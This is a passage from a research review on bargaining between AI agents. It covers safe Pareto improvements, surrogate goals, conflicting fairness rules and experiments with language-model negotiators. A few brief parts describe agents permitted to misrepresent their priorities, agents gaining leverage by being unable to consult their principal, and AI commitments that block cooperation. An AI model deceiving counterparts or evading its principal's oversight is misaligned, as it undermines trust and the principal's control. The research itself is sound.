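Finding these improvements can also take a lot of computation. Under the two assumptions above, deciding whether a game has one is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for all large games. The task becomes easy if agents can first play the game with meaningless tokens and then translate the result into real actions. Principals could then tell their agents to bargain as usual but replace any war with a lottery.

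*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) extends the approach to an outsider who decides which game others will play. A platform could use it to compare two sets of bargaining rules without predicting which equilibrium the agents will reach under either.

### Would anyone believe it, and would it last?

In the desert example, Aliceland has an incentive to cheat. An unarmed clash is really worth 1 to Aliceland, so it would gain by secretly giving its commission the true payoffs, which would lead the commission to demand the desert every time. It could gain even more by secretly sending an army. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore make each country's instruction visible, binding and conditional on the other country's instruction. Each commission plays the new game if its counterpart has an analogous instruction, and otherwise demands the desert with an army. A country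 that refuses can then get at most 0. They prove that such instructions can support any safe improvement in equilibrium if default play gives each principal at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent.

This is hard for real agents. Clifton calls safe Pareto improvements a failsafe for incompatible commitments, but adds that this version needs strong powers of commitment and disclosure. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) looks for improvements that rest on promises whose breach would be visible during play, such as a promise not to use certain actions. Others can easily see an army in the desert, but they can't tell from a single demand whether an agent's commission scores a clash as 1 instead of −3.

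The assumption that agents play similar games alike may also be wrong. People often use labels and context to coordinate, and Oesterheld and Conitzer exclude both from their model. A language model might treat the loss of a random file as trivial even if it is instructed to treat the file like the database. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* aims to make an agent respond to a threat to the file as it would to a threat to the database. It leaves the response to the database threat unchanged, because the other side may ignore the surrogate goal and threaten the database anyway.

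An altered goal may not survive retraining or an agent's redesign of itself. An agent that only imitates concern for the file has good reason to stop when a threat arrives. Fully adopting the goal removes that reason, but the agent will then protect the file even when nobody is threatening it. If a disk failure has a 1% chance of destroying the file, an agent that scores the loss at 100 would give up as much as 1 for a backup that is worthless to the firm. This waste would be smaller if the goal concerned an event that almost never happens by accident.

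### Who would agree, and to which improvement?

The extortionist in the database example gains nothing by switching to the random file. The firm could make the switch attractive by choosing something easier to destroy. But easier threats could also attract new extortionists, and the firm would lose money to them.

When two principals deal with each other through agents, each may worry that its agent will seem weak if it is known to accept a fallback. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) examines this problem for agents that can read each other's code and whose principals have probabilistic beliefs. Each agent is a program that has a default strategy and can renegotiate. It calculates what the two defaults would produce, then switches to a better outcome if the other program specifies the same one. Otherwise it plays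 its default.

They illustrate this with two AI assistants that must agree on a meeting slot. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants disagree, each principal gets 0. Each assistant may insist on its own principal's favourite because it expects the other to yield. If both assistants also name slot 3 as the fallback for a clash, each principal gets 1 instead of 0.

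DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each principal will prefer some renegotiating program to one that never renegotiates, given a tie-breaking rule in favour of renegotiation. They also assume that principals are certain nobody will punish willingness to renegotiate. More precisely, when two programs fail to renegotiate, each must treat the other as it would have treated the other's default program. This assumption is plausible for opponents who have nothing to gain from punishment, but it rules out the reputation for weakness that worries critics.

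The principals may also disagree about which improvement to adopt. In a variant of the desert game, one improvement turns the clash into a peaceful annexation by Aliceland, which Bobbesia likes less than the original version. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a principal can accept whichever safe improvement the other demands, since even the less favoured improvement is better than war. DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution. Under similar assumptions, each principal prefers a program that will renegotiate at least to the point where both receive the lowest payoff they could get in any efficient outcome, since neither expects to risk a worse deal by going that far.

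In the scheduling game, this guarantees each agent 1, although a coin toss between slots 1 and 2 would be worth an average of 2. In the bicycle sale it guarantees nothing, because the seller's worst efficient deal is a price of 40 and the buyer's is a price of 60, and at those prices they do no better than with no sale. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that the guarantee cannot be strengthened in general, even with repeated renegotiation.

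DiGiovanni argues in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* that these methods make conflict less damaging without shifting bargaining power or requiring the parties to agree on what is fair. But he warns that AI systems, or the people supervising them, might first make commitments that rule out such improvements, or weaken the other side's reasons to accept them. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes how to test models for this and invites collaborators.

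Under Sourbut and colleagues' measure of individual alignment, the sales bonus, the inflated floor and the false score of −3 would all count as departures from the principal's preferences. Yet the inflated floor prevents deals that both sides want, while the false score leaves the agents' bargaining unchanged and makes a failure to agree harmless. Whether the other side can see a departure matters as much as its form. A surrogate goal cannot deflect a threat if it is hidden, whereas a floor of 65 prevents the bicycle sale either way.

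## When nobody has specified what a fair deal is

An instruction can describe a principal's preferences perfectly without specifying how to share the gains from a deal. "Get me a good price" tells an agent which direction to bargain in, but not when the other side's demand is reasonable enough to accept. The agent's standard of fairness then comes from its developers or its training, and two agents may have different standards.

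Suppose Ana's firm and Ben's firm could share a warehouse. Plan A is worth 9 to Ana and 3 to Ben, plan B is worth 5 to each, and without an agreement both get nothing. An agent that maximises the sum of the gains chooses plan A, which totals 12 instead of 10. An agent that maximises the smaller gain chooses plan B, where it is 5 instead of 3. If each agent insists on its own rule, Ana and Ben get nothing, although either plan would have been better for both.

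*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) calls this normative disagreement, where the parties all want a deal but hold different standards of which deal is fair. It can happen without greed. If Ana's agent insists on plan B, which favours Ben, and Ben's agent insists on plan A, which favours Ana, the firms still get nothing.

### Several rules with a claim to be fair

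Economists have proposed several rules for choosing among efficient deals. If the firms can also draw lots between the plans, four of these rules each give a different answer for the warehouse.

| Rule | What it requires | Chance of plan A | Ana's average gain | Ben's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | The largest sum of gains | 100% | 9 | 3 |
| Nash | The largest product of gains | 62.5% | 7.5 | 3.75 |
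| Kalai–Smorodinsky | The same fraction, for each side, of the most it could get | 52.6% | 7.11 | 3.95 |
| Egalitarian | The largest minimum gain | 0% | 5 | 5 |

All four rules are efficient and impartial, meaning that swapping the parties' names doesn't change which plan they select. But the utilitarian and egalitarian rules depend on how one compares Ana's gains with Ben's. If an analyst divides all of Ana's figures by 3, plan A is worth 3 to each party, and plan B is worth 1.67 to Ana and 5 to Ben. The utilitarian rule then selects plan B instead of plan A, and the egalitarian rule selects plan A instead of plan B. So two principals who agree on a rule can still disagree about how to scale each party's gains.

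The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules don't depend on the scale used to measure each party's utility, but each has another drawback. Under the Nash rule, a party can end up worse off when some options become more valuable. The Kalai–Smorodinsky recommendation can change when an option that nobody would have chosen is removed.

Identifying a fair deal is hard in asymmetric games where reasonable rules select different deals. Many disputes are easier. In a symmetric game, every possible pair of payoffs is also possible with the parties swapped, and Stastny and colleagues argue that every impartial rule selects a fair coin toss. Some asymmetric games are easy too. If one option gives the parties 15 and 10 and the other gives them 1 and 11, no impartial rule favours the second.

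### Agents that trained apart

Stastny and colleagues studied what happens when two companies train bargaining agents separately and then deploy them against each other. Two of their four games, a repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, have a single outcome that everyone recognises as cooperative. In the Coin Game, an agent gains 1 for any coin it collects but loses 2 when the other agent takes a coin of the first agent's colour.

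The other two are asymmetric bargaining games. In one, both agents repeatedly choose B or S. If both choose B, one gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both choose S, they get 2 each, and if they choose differently, they get nothing. The other is a new version of the Coin Game in which two coins appear at once. The agents can collect the "cooperation coin" only by stepping on it together, and it benefits one of them more. Only the agent of the matching colour can collect the "disagreement coin". Always sharing the cooperation coin maximises the total payoff, but a rule that also accounts for inequality lets the less favoured agent sometimes take a disagreement coin.

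The agents learned by one of two methods. With LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), each agent accounts for how changing its own behaviour will affect what its partner learns next. LOLA has no explicit fairness rule, but the second method, a form of tit-for-tat, needs one. It trains a cooperative policy that maximises a chosen measure of welfare and a punishment policy that minimises the partner's reward, and it switches to punishment when the partner departs from the cooperative plan. These agents used either the utilitarian rule or an inequity-averse rule, which subtracts a penalty from the total reward when the agents' recent rewards differ.

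After training, they tested each agent with its training partner (self-play) and with partners from other training runs (cross-play). They scored each pair by every fairness rule used in the game, on a scale from 0 for a breakdown to 1 for the best possible result, and kept the highest score, so a pair wasn't penalized for following one reasonable rule instead of another.

In the two games with a single cooperative outcome, agents from different training runs usually cooperated. In the bargaining games, their scores fell slightly when they followed the same rule and sharply when they followed different ones. Nobody had given the LOLA agents a rule, but some still clashed in the B-or-S game because separate training runs had converged on different efficient outcomes.

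The cross-play scores of the tit-for-tat agents in the new Coin Game show how large the drop could be:

| First agent's rule | Second agent utilitarian | Second agent inequity-averse | Second agent accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Utilitarian** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Inequity-averse** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Accepts either** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

A utilitarian first agent scored 0.82 with a utilitarian partner but only 0.12 with an inequity-averse one. When the first agent was inequity-averse and its partner utilitarian, they scored 0.92, so different rules don't always cause a breakdown. This is probably because only the low-scoring pairing led to punishment. An agent that expects its partner to share every cooperation coin may treat an extra disagreement coin as cheating. In the reverse pairing, one agent would tolerate extra coins, but the other's rule gives it no reason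 to take them. The researchers observed agents punishing moves that followed a different impartial rule.

The agents knew each other's rewards, so hidden preferences can't explain the loss. But the disagreement in the experiment was more clear-cut than it would be in practice. In the B-or-S game, for example, the researchers discarded training runs in which agents with the utilitarian rule had learned the egalitarian outcome. The results show that normative disagreement can destroy most of the gains from cooperation, but not how often this would happen between commercial agents.

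### Agents that can change their rule

Stastny and colleagues' remedy is a norm-adaptive policy, which can follow different rules in different circumstances. They gave a tit-for-tat agent a list of acceptable fairness rules instead of just one. The agent starts with a rule from the list and draws again from the list if its partner seems to be following a different fairness rule. It punishes its partner only for behaviour that looks like real cheating.

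Letting agents accept more than one fairness rule recovered most of the loss. In the pairing that had scored 0.12, the score rose to 0.69 when the inequity-averse agent would also accept the utilitarian rule, and to 0.91 when the utilitarian agent would also accept the inequity-averse one. In the B-or-S game, adaptive pairs came close to the Pareto frontier and failed only when their lists of acceptable rules had none in common.

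Long lists can slow agreement. If two agents have the same list of n rules and each draws one at random after every clash, they match with probability 1/n each time, so they waste n − 1 rounds on average, which is one round with two rules and nine with ten. Stastny and colleagues suggest giving a higher probability to rules that a partner is likely to follow. The method also requires developers to write the list in advance, and agents could still disagree about how to choose between its rules.

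### The price of being flexible

An agent that accepts several rules can be exploited by one that accepts only its favourite. Suppose that two flexible agents in the warehouse example choose each plan half the time. The average gains, Ana's first, are then:

| | Ben's agent flexible | Ben's agent accepts only plan B |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana's agent flexible** | 7, 4 | 5, 5 |
| **Ana's agent accepts only plan A** | 9, 3 | 0, 0 |

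Ana does better with a rigid agent if the chance that Ben's agent is rigid is below 2/7, and Ben does better with one if the chance that Ana's is rigid is below 1/4. In the equilibrium where both principals randomise, Ana's agent is rigid with probability 1/4 and Ben's with probability 2/7, so both agents are rigid and the deal is lost in 1 case in 14.

Agents have the same incentives here as when they bind themselves to tough prices, but a rigid agent can now present its demand as a matter of principle. Its counterpart may be unable to tell whether the agent sincerely holds its standard of fairness or chose it for convenience.

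Stastny and colleagues argue that no algorithm can escape this trade-off entirely, even if the agents can talk. In the warehouse example, suppose that the policies for plan A form an equilibrium and so do the policies for plan B. If Ben's agent follows its plan B policy, Ana's agent cannot gain by switching to its plan A policy, so this mismatch gives Ana at most the 5 she would get under plan B. By the same argument, it gives Ben at most the 3 he would get under plan A. Either plan would therefore be better for one principal and no worse for the other. An agent that reaches an efficient deal with every partner must use a policy that is not part of an equilibrium, so some partner can gain by exploiting it.

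The actual result can be much worse than 5 and 3. Stastny and colleagues construct equilibrium policies that punish forever after the first departure from their own rule. When two such policies follow different rules, each agent eventually gets no more than it could secure against a hostile opponent. Safe Pareto improvements could make the conflict less damaging, but they wouldn't settle which rule is fair.

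### Fairness among language models

Unlike the agents of 2021, which were small policies trained from scratch for one game, language models can discuss why a demand is fair and have learned from large amounts of human writing about fairness. Experiments since 2025 are therefore a better guide to current systems.

One of these, *Sharing the Road* (Zhou, Chen and Li, 2026), used Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small language model, for two agents that divided road space between self-driving and human-driven cars. In each of up to five rounds, each agent publicly claimed a share, and they had a deal once their combined claims fitted on the road. When the prompts told both agents to get as much as possible, they agreed in 31.85% of 135 trials. When the prompts told both to find a division that was fair to both sides, they agreed in 99.26%. The fair agents often left part of the road unclaimed, so only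 98 of their trials (72.59%) met the researchers' standard of efficiency, but that was still more than the 42 for the agents told to get as much as possible.

The prompts didn't define "fair", and the agents' idea of it could shift. In another condition, only the agent for human-driven cars was told to be fair. When both agents also received general facts about traffic and safety, their agreement rate fell from 70.37% to 54.81%. The agent told to be fair then cited human reaction times and the need for larger safety gaps to justify claiming more space. Zhou and colleagues suggest that it interpreted fairness as meeting different safety needs rather than conceding road space. *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026) reports that 330 of 1,080 trials failed. Agents under pressure from the other side more often raised their claims in talks that failed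 and lowered them in talks that succeeded.

Other experiments suggest that the standard of fairness depends on context. In a small test in *Interactional Fairness in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), an agent accepted a politely justified 6:4 split 60% of the time in a collaborative setting and never in a competitive one. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports that agents still acted alike when their valuations differed slightly, but switched abruptly to selfish play when the difference was large. Even when models keep to equal splits, the splits can be wasteful, as they were in nearly half of the cases in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026).

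A developer could try to avoid this by telling the agent which rule to follow. Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, tried this in 600 simulated debates over scarce hospital resources. One agent received documents about an ethical framework, while its counterpart had either no framework or a prompt to discriminate between patients. Giving an agent a framework didn't reliably make it score best on that framework's own measure. Its plans scored 5.17 on expected survival, the utilitarian measure, when it had utilitarian documents, but 5.54 when its documents favoured disadvantaged patients.

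Debate didn't remove the differences between the agents either. When one agent had documents on protecting the worst-off and the other had none, the first agent's final plan met 67% of the worst-served patient's needs and the second's met 37%. This is only an indirect test of normative disagreement, because Chaki and colleagues never paired two different ethical frameworks and the agents didn't have to agree on a single plan.

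Training agents together does not necessarily give them a shared idea of fairness. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), training a buyer and a seller together led to aggressive bargaining that favoured the seller and reduced total welfare.

Researchers also need a fairness rule to judge the results. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) counts a deal as fair and efficient if it lies close to the Pareto frontier and the product of the two sides' shares of the surplus is at least 0.20. On the frontier, each side must therefore get at least 28%. Claude and GPT-5.4 met this rule only about 8% of the time, but a different rule would give a different figure. Researchers cannot always tell from the total gains which standard an agent follows. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), people made strategic concessions out of fairness while language models accepted most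 offers, but both behaviours could produce similar total gains.

No published experiment appears to have repeated the 2021 test with language models, where two agents have different fairness rules and lose everything if they fail to agree. The road agents faced a milder penalty. If they hadn't agreed after five rounds, they received shares in proportion to traffic, worth about two-thirds as much as an immediate deal.

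Some researchers would prefer to settle the standard before the agents meet. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) proposes aligning AI with norms that the people affected would agree on, if necessary by working out what they would accept in a hypothetical negotiation. If they can't agree and outsiders are hardly affected, then according to the paper little is lost when each party uses its own system and forgoes the gains from cooperation. That may be acceptable for a warehouse, but inefficient bargaining is a problem because it wastes those same gains. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) suggests that agents could make commitments to each other based on values, but leaves open how to stop an agent from falsely claiming to have principles.

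### When trying to help is not enough

An agent is intent-aligned if it tries to do what its principal wants. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni argued in 2022 that intent alignment does not guarantee that an agent will avoid pointless deadlocks, even though its principal wouldn't want them.

The argument concerns "unendorsed" conflict, meaning conflict that the principal, on reflection, would have rejected when deploying the agent. If Ana would really rather have nothing than accept 5, a breakdown is her own choice, and a better agent wouldn't prevent it. An intent-aligned agent enters an unendorsed conflict only if two things go wrong. First, the agent lacks a skill needed for cooperation or misunderstands a preference that matters for cooperation. Second, consulting the principal fails to prevent the conflict.

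One such preference is how bad a particular conflict would be. Suppose Ana's agent can accept plan B or hold out for plan A, and it puts the chance that Ben's side gives in at 70%. If a breakdown is worth 0 to Ana, holding out is worth 0.7 × 9 = 6.3 on average, which is more than the 5 she gets from plan B. But if she has already given up her old warehouse, a breakdown might be worth −20 to her, and holding out is then worth only 6.3 − 0.3 × 20 = 0.3. An agent that doesn't know about the warehouse would hold out in an attempt to help her, even though plan B is much better for her.

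The agent may also misjudge how its principal would want it to bargain. Ana may not want her agent to make threats or bind itself early, or she may want it to give weight to Ben's idea of fairness. She may never have thought about these questions, in which case she may have no settled preference for the agent to discover.

### When asking fails

The main objection is that the agent could ask. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni agree that an intent-aligned agent should check its understanding whenever possible, especially before doing anything irreversible. In the warehouse example, one question about the cost of a breakdown would be enough.

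But the agent has to realise that the question is worth asking. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that a breakdown would leave Ana 20 worse off. If that is true, asking would lead the agent to take 5 instead of a gamble worth 0.3, a gain of 4.7. The question is therefore worth 0.47 on average, and if interrupting Ana means a loss of 0.5, the agent doesn't ask. With a 20% chance, the question would be worth 0.94, and the agent would ask. An agent that is confidently wrong about how bad a conflict would be also undervalues the question that would correct it. Developers could require the agent to ask before any serious step, but it would still have to recognise which steps are serious.

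Ana's agent may also have too little time to consult her. If Ben's agent makes an offer that expires in ten seconds, Ana can't answer in time. She could authorise certain decisions in advance, but then she has to anticipate the situations that will call for them.

Sometimes a principal has a reason not to be consulted. If Ben's agent knows that Ana would accept plan B if her agent asked her, it can hold out until her agent does. Ana's agent is therefore in a stronger bargaining position if it visibly cannot reach her. But if Ben makes himself unavailable for the same reason, neither principal can step in to stop a clash that both would reject.

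Ana's answer can depend on how the question is worded. "Ben is refusing the plan with the largest total. Shall I hold firm?" and "Ben is offering an equal split. Shall I accept?" describe the same situation, and Ana might say yes to both, even though the answers conflict. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni call for research on how to prevent the corruption of AI-assisted deliberation about bargaining. They also want to stop agents from locking in bad commitments early, since advice is useless after a commitment is binding.

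Even a perfect consultation reveals only one side's standard of fairness. Ana may sincerely consider plan A fair while Ben sincerely prefers plan B. Each would rather give way than get nothing, but would like the other to give way first.

Consultation could fail in these ways, but the argument does not estimate how often it would. Consultation may work well in slow negotiations with modest stakes, and trials with real users can test this. The argument is stronger for fast or irreversible decisions.

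### Could aligned assistants solve the problem later?

Another reply is that this research can wait, because capable and aligned AI assistants might later do it much faster than people can now. This includes research on how to choose between competing standards of fairness.

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni partly accept this. They recommend giving low priority to questions that can be deferred and working first on how to use aligned assistants to reduce conflict. One goal is a manual for the people who oversee such systems, which might include instructions to prevent some kinds of reasoning altogether. Deferral is risky if agents make binding commitments before the assistants give their advice. An assistant may find a better procedure for Ana and Ben, but whether they should get 9 and 3 or 5 and 5 isn't a technical question that research can settle. An assistant that works for only one of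 them may also recommend a procedure that favours that person.

The reply also assumes that aligned assistants will exist in time, but AI systems might become misaligned beyond correction before they can contribute much to the research. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni think some precautions could help even then. One is to stop rewarding systems in training for outscoring each other, which removes that incentive for spite whatever goals the systems acquire. They consider such broad changes more likely to work on a misaligned agent than precise changes to how it bargains. Making agents flexible about fairness rules seems closer to a precise change, so it may depend on intent alignment succeeding first.

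## Experiments on how well language models read each other's preferences

In most experiments on bargaining between language models, each agent's prompt contains a table of its own payoffs. The table replaces a principal's description of its preferences, and researchers can calculate from both tables what every possible deal is worth. Agents with complete tables can still waste value if they fail to work out the other side's preferences, or if they have that information but bargain badly.

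Ana and Ben's shared computing budget illustrates the difference. Ana mainly values processor time and Ben mainly values storage, so trading is worth 8 to each, while splitting both resources in half is worth only 5. Suppose each agent now has the right weights for its own user but assumes that the other user has the same priorities. Neither agent expects the other to accept the trade, so they probably split everything in half. In this case, they have failed to infer each other's preferences. If both agents know all the weights and still split everything in half, they have failed to use what they know.

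An agent can use its knowledge of the other side's preferences badly and still reach an efficient deal. Ana's agent might know that Ben wants storage, give him all of it without asking for anything in return, and then split the processor time. Ana gets 4 and Ben gets 9, which is efficient but a poor deal for Ana.

### Easy agreement and poor deals

The preprint *Mind or Message?* tests whether agents can infer preferences from a conversation. Its researchers generated 40 negotiations over a job offer or a supplier contract. Each has five issues with five possible settings, which makes 3,125 possible deals. Each side divides 100 points among the issues in its own way:

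- Two issues matter much more to one side than to the other, so both sides can gain by trading them.
- One issue matters equally to both sides, and they want opposite settings.
- One issue is compatible, meaning that both sides want the same setting.
- One issue matters little to either side.

Each agent saw only its own points and reservation value, which was 30% of the most it could score. Models from two families, which the preprint does not name, negotiated each scenario four times. They negotiated twice in each arrangement of roles, once under instructions to describe their priorities truthfully and once with permission to misrepresent them.

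These 160 negotiations averaged about six turns, and 96.2% ended in agreement. The baseline for the agents' deals was a package drawn at random from all those both sides would accept.

| | Agents' deals | Random acceptable deal |
|---|---|---|
| On the Pareto frontier | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Joint value lost | 20.5% | 24.1% |
| Best setting missed on the compatible issue | 76.6% | 75.2% |

The frontier is a strict test, since only about 1 in 90 acceptable packages passes it. Joint value, the sum of both sides' points, better shows how much the agents wasted. By this measure, they did reliably but only slightly better than chance. In the preprint, their results on the other two measures did not differ reliably from chance.

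The compatible issue is the most revealing, because neither side has to give anything up to reach the best outcome. Suppose an early start date is worth 12 points to an employer and 9 to a candidate. If their agents compromise on a date halfway along the scale, the employer loses 6 points and the candidate loses 4.5.

People make this mistake too. Psychologists call it the incompatibility bias, and it is closely related to the fixed-pie error. *Mind or Message?* cites experiments on this bias by Thompson and Hastie (1990) and presents the agents' results as a sign of it. This is plausible, because an agent has no selfish reason to move away from its own favourite setting. Whoever proposed the final package must have either made a concession the other side didn't want or chosen the setting carelessly. Carelessness would explain the match with the random rate just as well.

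Deception explains little of the loss. Agents allowed to misrepresent their priorities lost 21.6% of the joint value, and agents told to be truthful lost 19.5%. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, and even if it were real, most of the loss would remain without deception.

### Readers that project their own priorities

To test how much a reader could learn from these conversations, a language model read the fixed transcripts and reported what each side wanted. When it read from one negotiator's position, it correctly named the other side's top priority 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. It recognised the compatible issue 36.9% of the time. Its estimates of the other side's reservation value were off by an average of 22.9 points on a 100-point scale, enough to misjudge whether a deal was possible. Its stated confidence was almost the same whether it was right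 or wrong.

In the main test, the model read each transcript as an outsider with its own stake in similar deals, and only its own payoffs changed between versions. In one version, its points table matched the priorities of the negotiator it had to describe, and in the other the table reversed them. The model's stake was no evidence about the negotiator, so its answers should have been the same in both versions. But it identified the negotiator's top priority 66.6% of the time with the matching table and 51.6% with the reversed one. The preprint calls this egocentric projection, meaning that the model relies on its own priorities when the conversation leaves the negotiator's unclear.

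Superficial changes had less effect. Rewriting a negotiator's messages in a more assertive or more accommodating tone changed the reader's accuracy by 5.3 percentage points. Describing the negotiator as senior or junior did not change accuracy, although "senior" raised the estimated reservation value by about 1 point.

An outside reader given neither altered table scored 53.8%, so most of the 15-point gap comes from the matching table raising scores. A test in which both sides have similar preferences will therefore overstate how well agents read each other's preferences.

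Projection has close human parallels. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) reviews research in which listeners interpret messages from their own perspective by default, and speakers overestimate how visible their intentions are. The model made an error similar to the speakers' when it answered questions about the frozen transcripts. When it read as a negotiator, it expected the other side to know its true top priority 68.8% of the time, but the other side identified that priority 51.2% of the time. An agent that thinks it has made its priorities clear has little reason to state them again.

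The same predictions matched the other side's actual answers 72.5% of the time, including many wrong answers. The researchers conclude that agents track the conversation better than the preferences behind it. But the same model produced both the predictions and the answers, so it may just have been good at predicting itself.

Using only one reader model limits the other results too. Projection appeared regardless of which model family played which role in the transcripts, but a different reader might project less. Misreading is also only weakly linked to bad deals. Agents lost 20.0% of the joint value in the half of the negotiations with the more accurate readings, compared with 21.3% in the other half. They did get the compatible issue right more often in the more accurate half, in 26.7% of deals instead of 18.8%. If misreading were the whole problem, one would expect a larger difference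 in joint value.

### When agents know what the other side wants

A more direct test is to tell agents the other side's preferences. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) did this in a simulated car sale with ten terms, including price, delivery date, colour and warranty. Two copies of the language model Qwen3-235B negotiated 100 sales in each condition, with new random preference weights for each sale. An informed agent was given a list rating the other side's preferences as critical, important or flexible, along with advice to demand something in return for every concession. Each agent's score runs from 0 at its walk-away point to 1 for its ideal deal.

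| Who was informed | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Total | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 1.096 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 1.106 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 1.120 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 1.148 | 14% |

Informing only the seller helped the buyer and hurt the seller. The same happened with DeepSeek-R1, a model from another company, although its sellers lost less.

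Cosentino and colleagues used a language model to extract each agent's beliefs about the other side from its written reasoning. By the middle of a negotiation, more than 70% of the informed buyers' beliefs were correct, meaning that they named one of the seller's five most important terms and which way the seller wanted it to go. Because the informed agents had the list in their prompt, this mostly shows that they kept it in mind, not that they could have worked it out for themselves, though uninformed agents also did better than chance.

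The sellers usually gave buyers what they wanted and got little in return. When the two sides preferred different car models, interiors, warranties or service packages, the buyer got its choice in 63–91% of cases, depending on the term. Sellers who conceded the car model or interior got nearly the same price as those who didn't. In 123 sedan sales, the first price that either side proposed was a much better guide to the final price than how much either side cared about price.

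Much of this is redistribution, as when Ana's agent gives away the storage. A second set of trials measured efficiency directly, as the average distance between a deal and the Pareto frontier. Informing both agents reduced this distance by about a third with each model, from 0.084 to 0.053 with Qwen and from 0.109 to 0.074 with DeepSeek.

These distances cover only completed deals. Informed Qwen agents failed to reach a deal in 13% of trials, compared with 5% for uninformed agents. If each failure counts as zero for both sides, the average total was slightly lower for informed agents, at 1.01 compared with 1.05. The failure rate is noisy, though, since the same uninformed agents had failed in 13% of the first set of trials.

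Cosentino and colleagues also tried a template that required each agent to name a concession and a demand before every offer. The template didn't bring informed agents closer to the frontier, and the failure rate of informed Qwen agents rose from 13% to 20%. In one negotiation, the buyer offered a 15% down payment in exchange for a $7,000 allowance on its old car. The seller then offered accessories in exchange for returning the allowance to $5,000. Each offer was a reasonable trade on its own, but the seller's reversed the buyer's trade instead of adding to it.

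### Why better reading is not enough

The two studies are consistent if inferring preferences and using them are separate steps, and agents are weak at both. In *Mind or Message?*, agents had to learn the other side's priorities from the conversation, and a reader of the same conversation could identify the top priority only about half the time. Cosentino and colleagues largely removed that difficulty in the car sale, yet about two-thirds of the distance to the frontier remained. Better inference would probably help, but agents would still waste much of the value until they became better at assembling packages.

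This conclusion combines results from different models, scenarios and measures, so the proportions are only a rough guide. The car agents also received a ranking instead of exact weights, so some of the remaining loss may come from missing information. A seller that knows price is critical and colour is flexible, for example, still doesn't know how many dollars a colour is worth to the buyer.

*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) avoids this uncertainty by making the payoffs fully visible. In its experiment, copies of Qwen3-Next-80B represented three groups. One representative requested a plan, and another, the proposer, chose one plan to put to a vote. If any representative voted no, every group received a fallback payoff. The proposer saw what each plan would pay each group and was reminded that it needed all three votes.

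In one game, the fallback gave the three groups 41, 42 and 42, with the proposer's group listed first. The second representative requested a plan that gave them 51, 58 and 60, but the proposer offered one that gave them 77, 33 and 71. The second representative voted no, and all three groups got the fallback. The proposer had also passed over a plan that gave them 57, 47 and 50, which was better for its own group than the requested plan and better for the other two groups than the fallback.

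Two of the four plans in each game would have benefited everyone, but such a plan passed in only 6 of 60 games. When the proposer also saw how many groups would gain from each plan, the number rose to 31, about what random choice would give. Every proposal that benefited all three groups passed, so the failures came from the proposer's choices. Misread preferences cannot explain those choices, because the payoffs were in the prompt. The proposer seems to have pursued the highest payoff for its own group without accounting for the veto. Ali tested only one model this way. The proposer could make only one offer, so the failure rate may not carry over to longer negotiations.

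### Comparison with ideal bargainers

Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that private information can make some losses unavoidable, even for agents that reason perfectly. Scoring agents against the best possible deal can therefore count these losses as the agents' mistakes. It is fairer to compare them with an ideal agent that faces the same uncertainty.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) used such a benchmark for a supply contract. A buyer and a seller negotiate how many units to order and how much to pay in total. Each unit costs 30 to make and retails at 60. Only the buyer knows whether average demand will be 80 or 40 units, and the seller considers both equally likely. The two agents alternate offers for up to ten rounds, and each extra round reduces a deal's value at a rate both know. The benchmark is an equilibrium in which both agents respond optimally and draw correct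 conclusions from each other's offers.

Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In the main set of 2,160, each model negotiated with a copy of itself.

| | Agreement | Average rounds | Share of possible surplus | Share after the cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship models | 100.0% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% |
| Mid-tier models | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% |
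| Baseline models | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% |
| All models | 98.9% | 2.98 | 95.4% | 66.2% |
| Ideal agents | 100.0% | 1.25 | 100.0% | 96.4% |

Counting losses from delay, the ideal agents lose 3.6% of the surplus because the seller sometimes needs a second round to learn which buyer it faces. The language models lose 33.8%, so about 30 percentage points of their loss come from the way they bargain.

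The figure depends heavily on how quickly deals are assumed to lose value. If a deal worth 100 loses 10% of its value with each extra round, it is worth 81 in the third round. At 60%, the steepest rate in the experiment, it is worth 16. Software agents exchange offers in seconds, so few principals would lose this much from two extra rounds. Liang and Xu describe the discounted figures as a stress test. However, the agents knew the rates and still took more than twice as many rounds as the benchmark.

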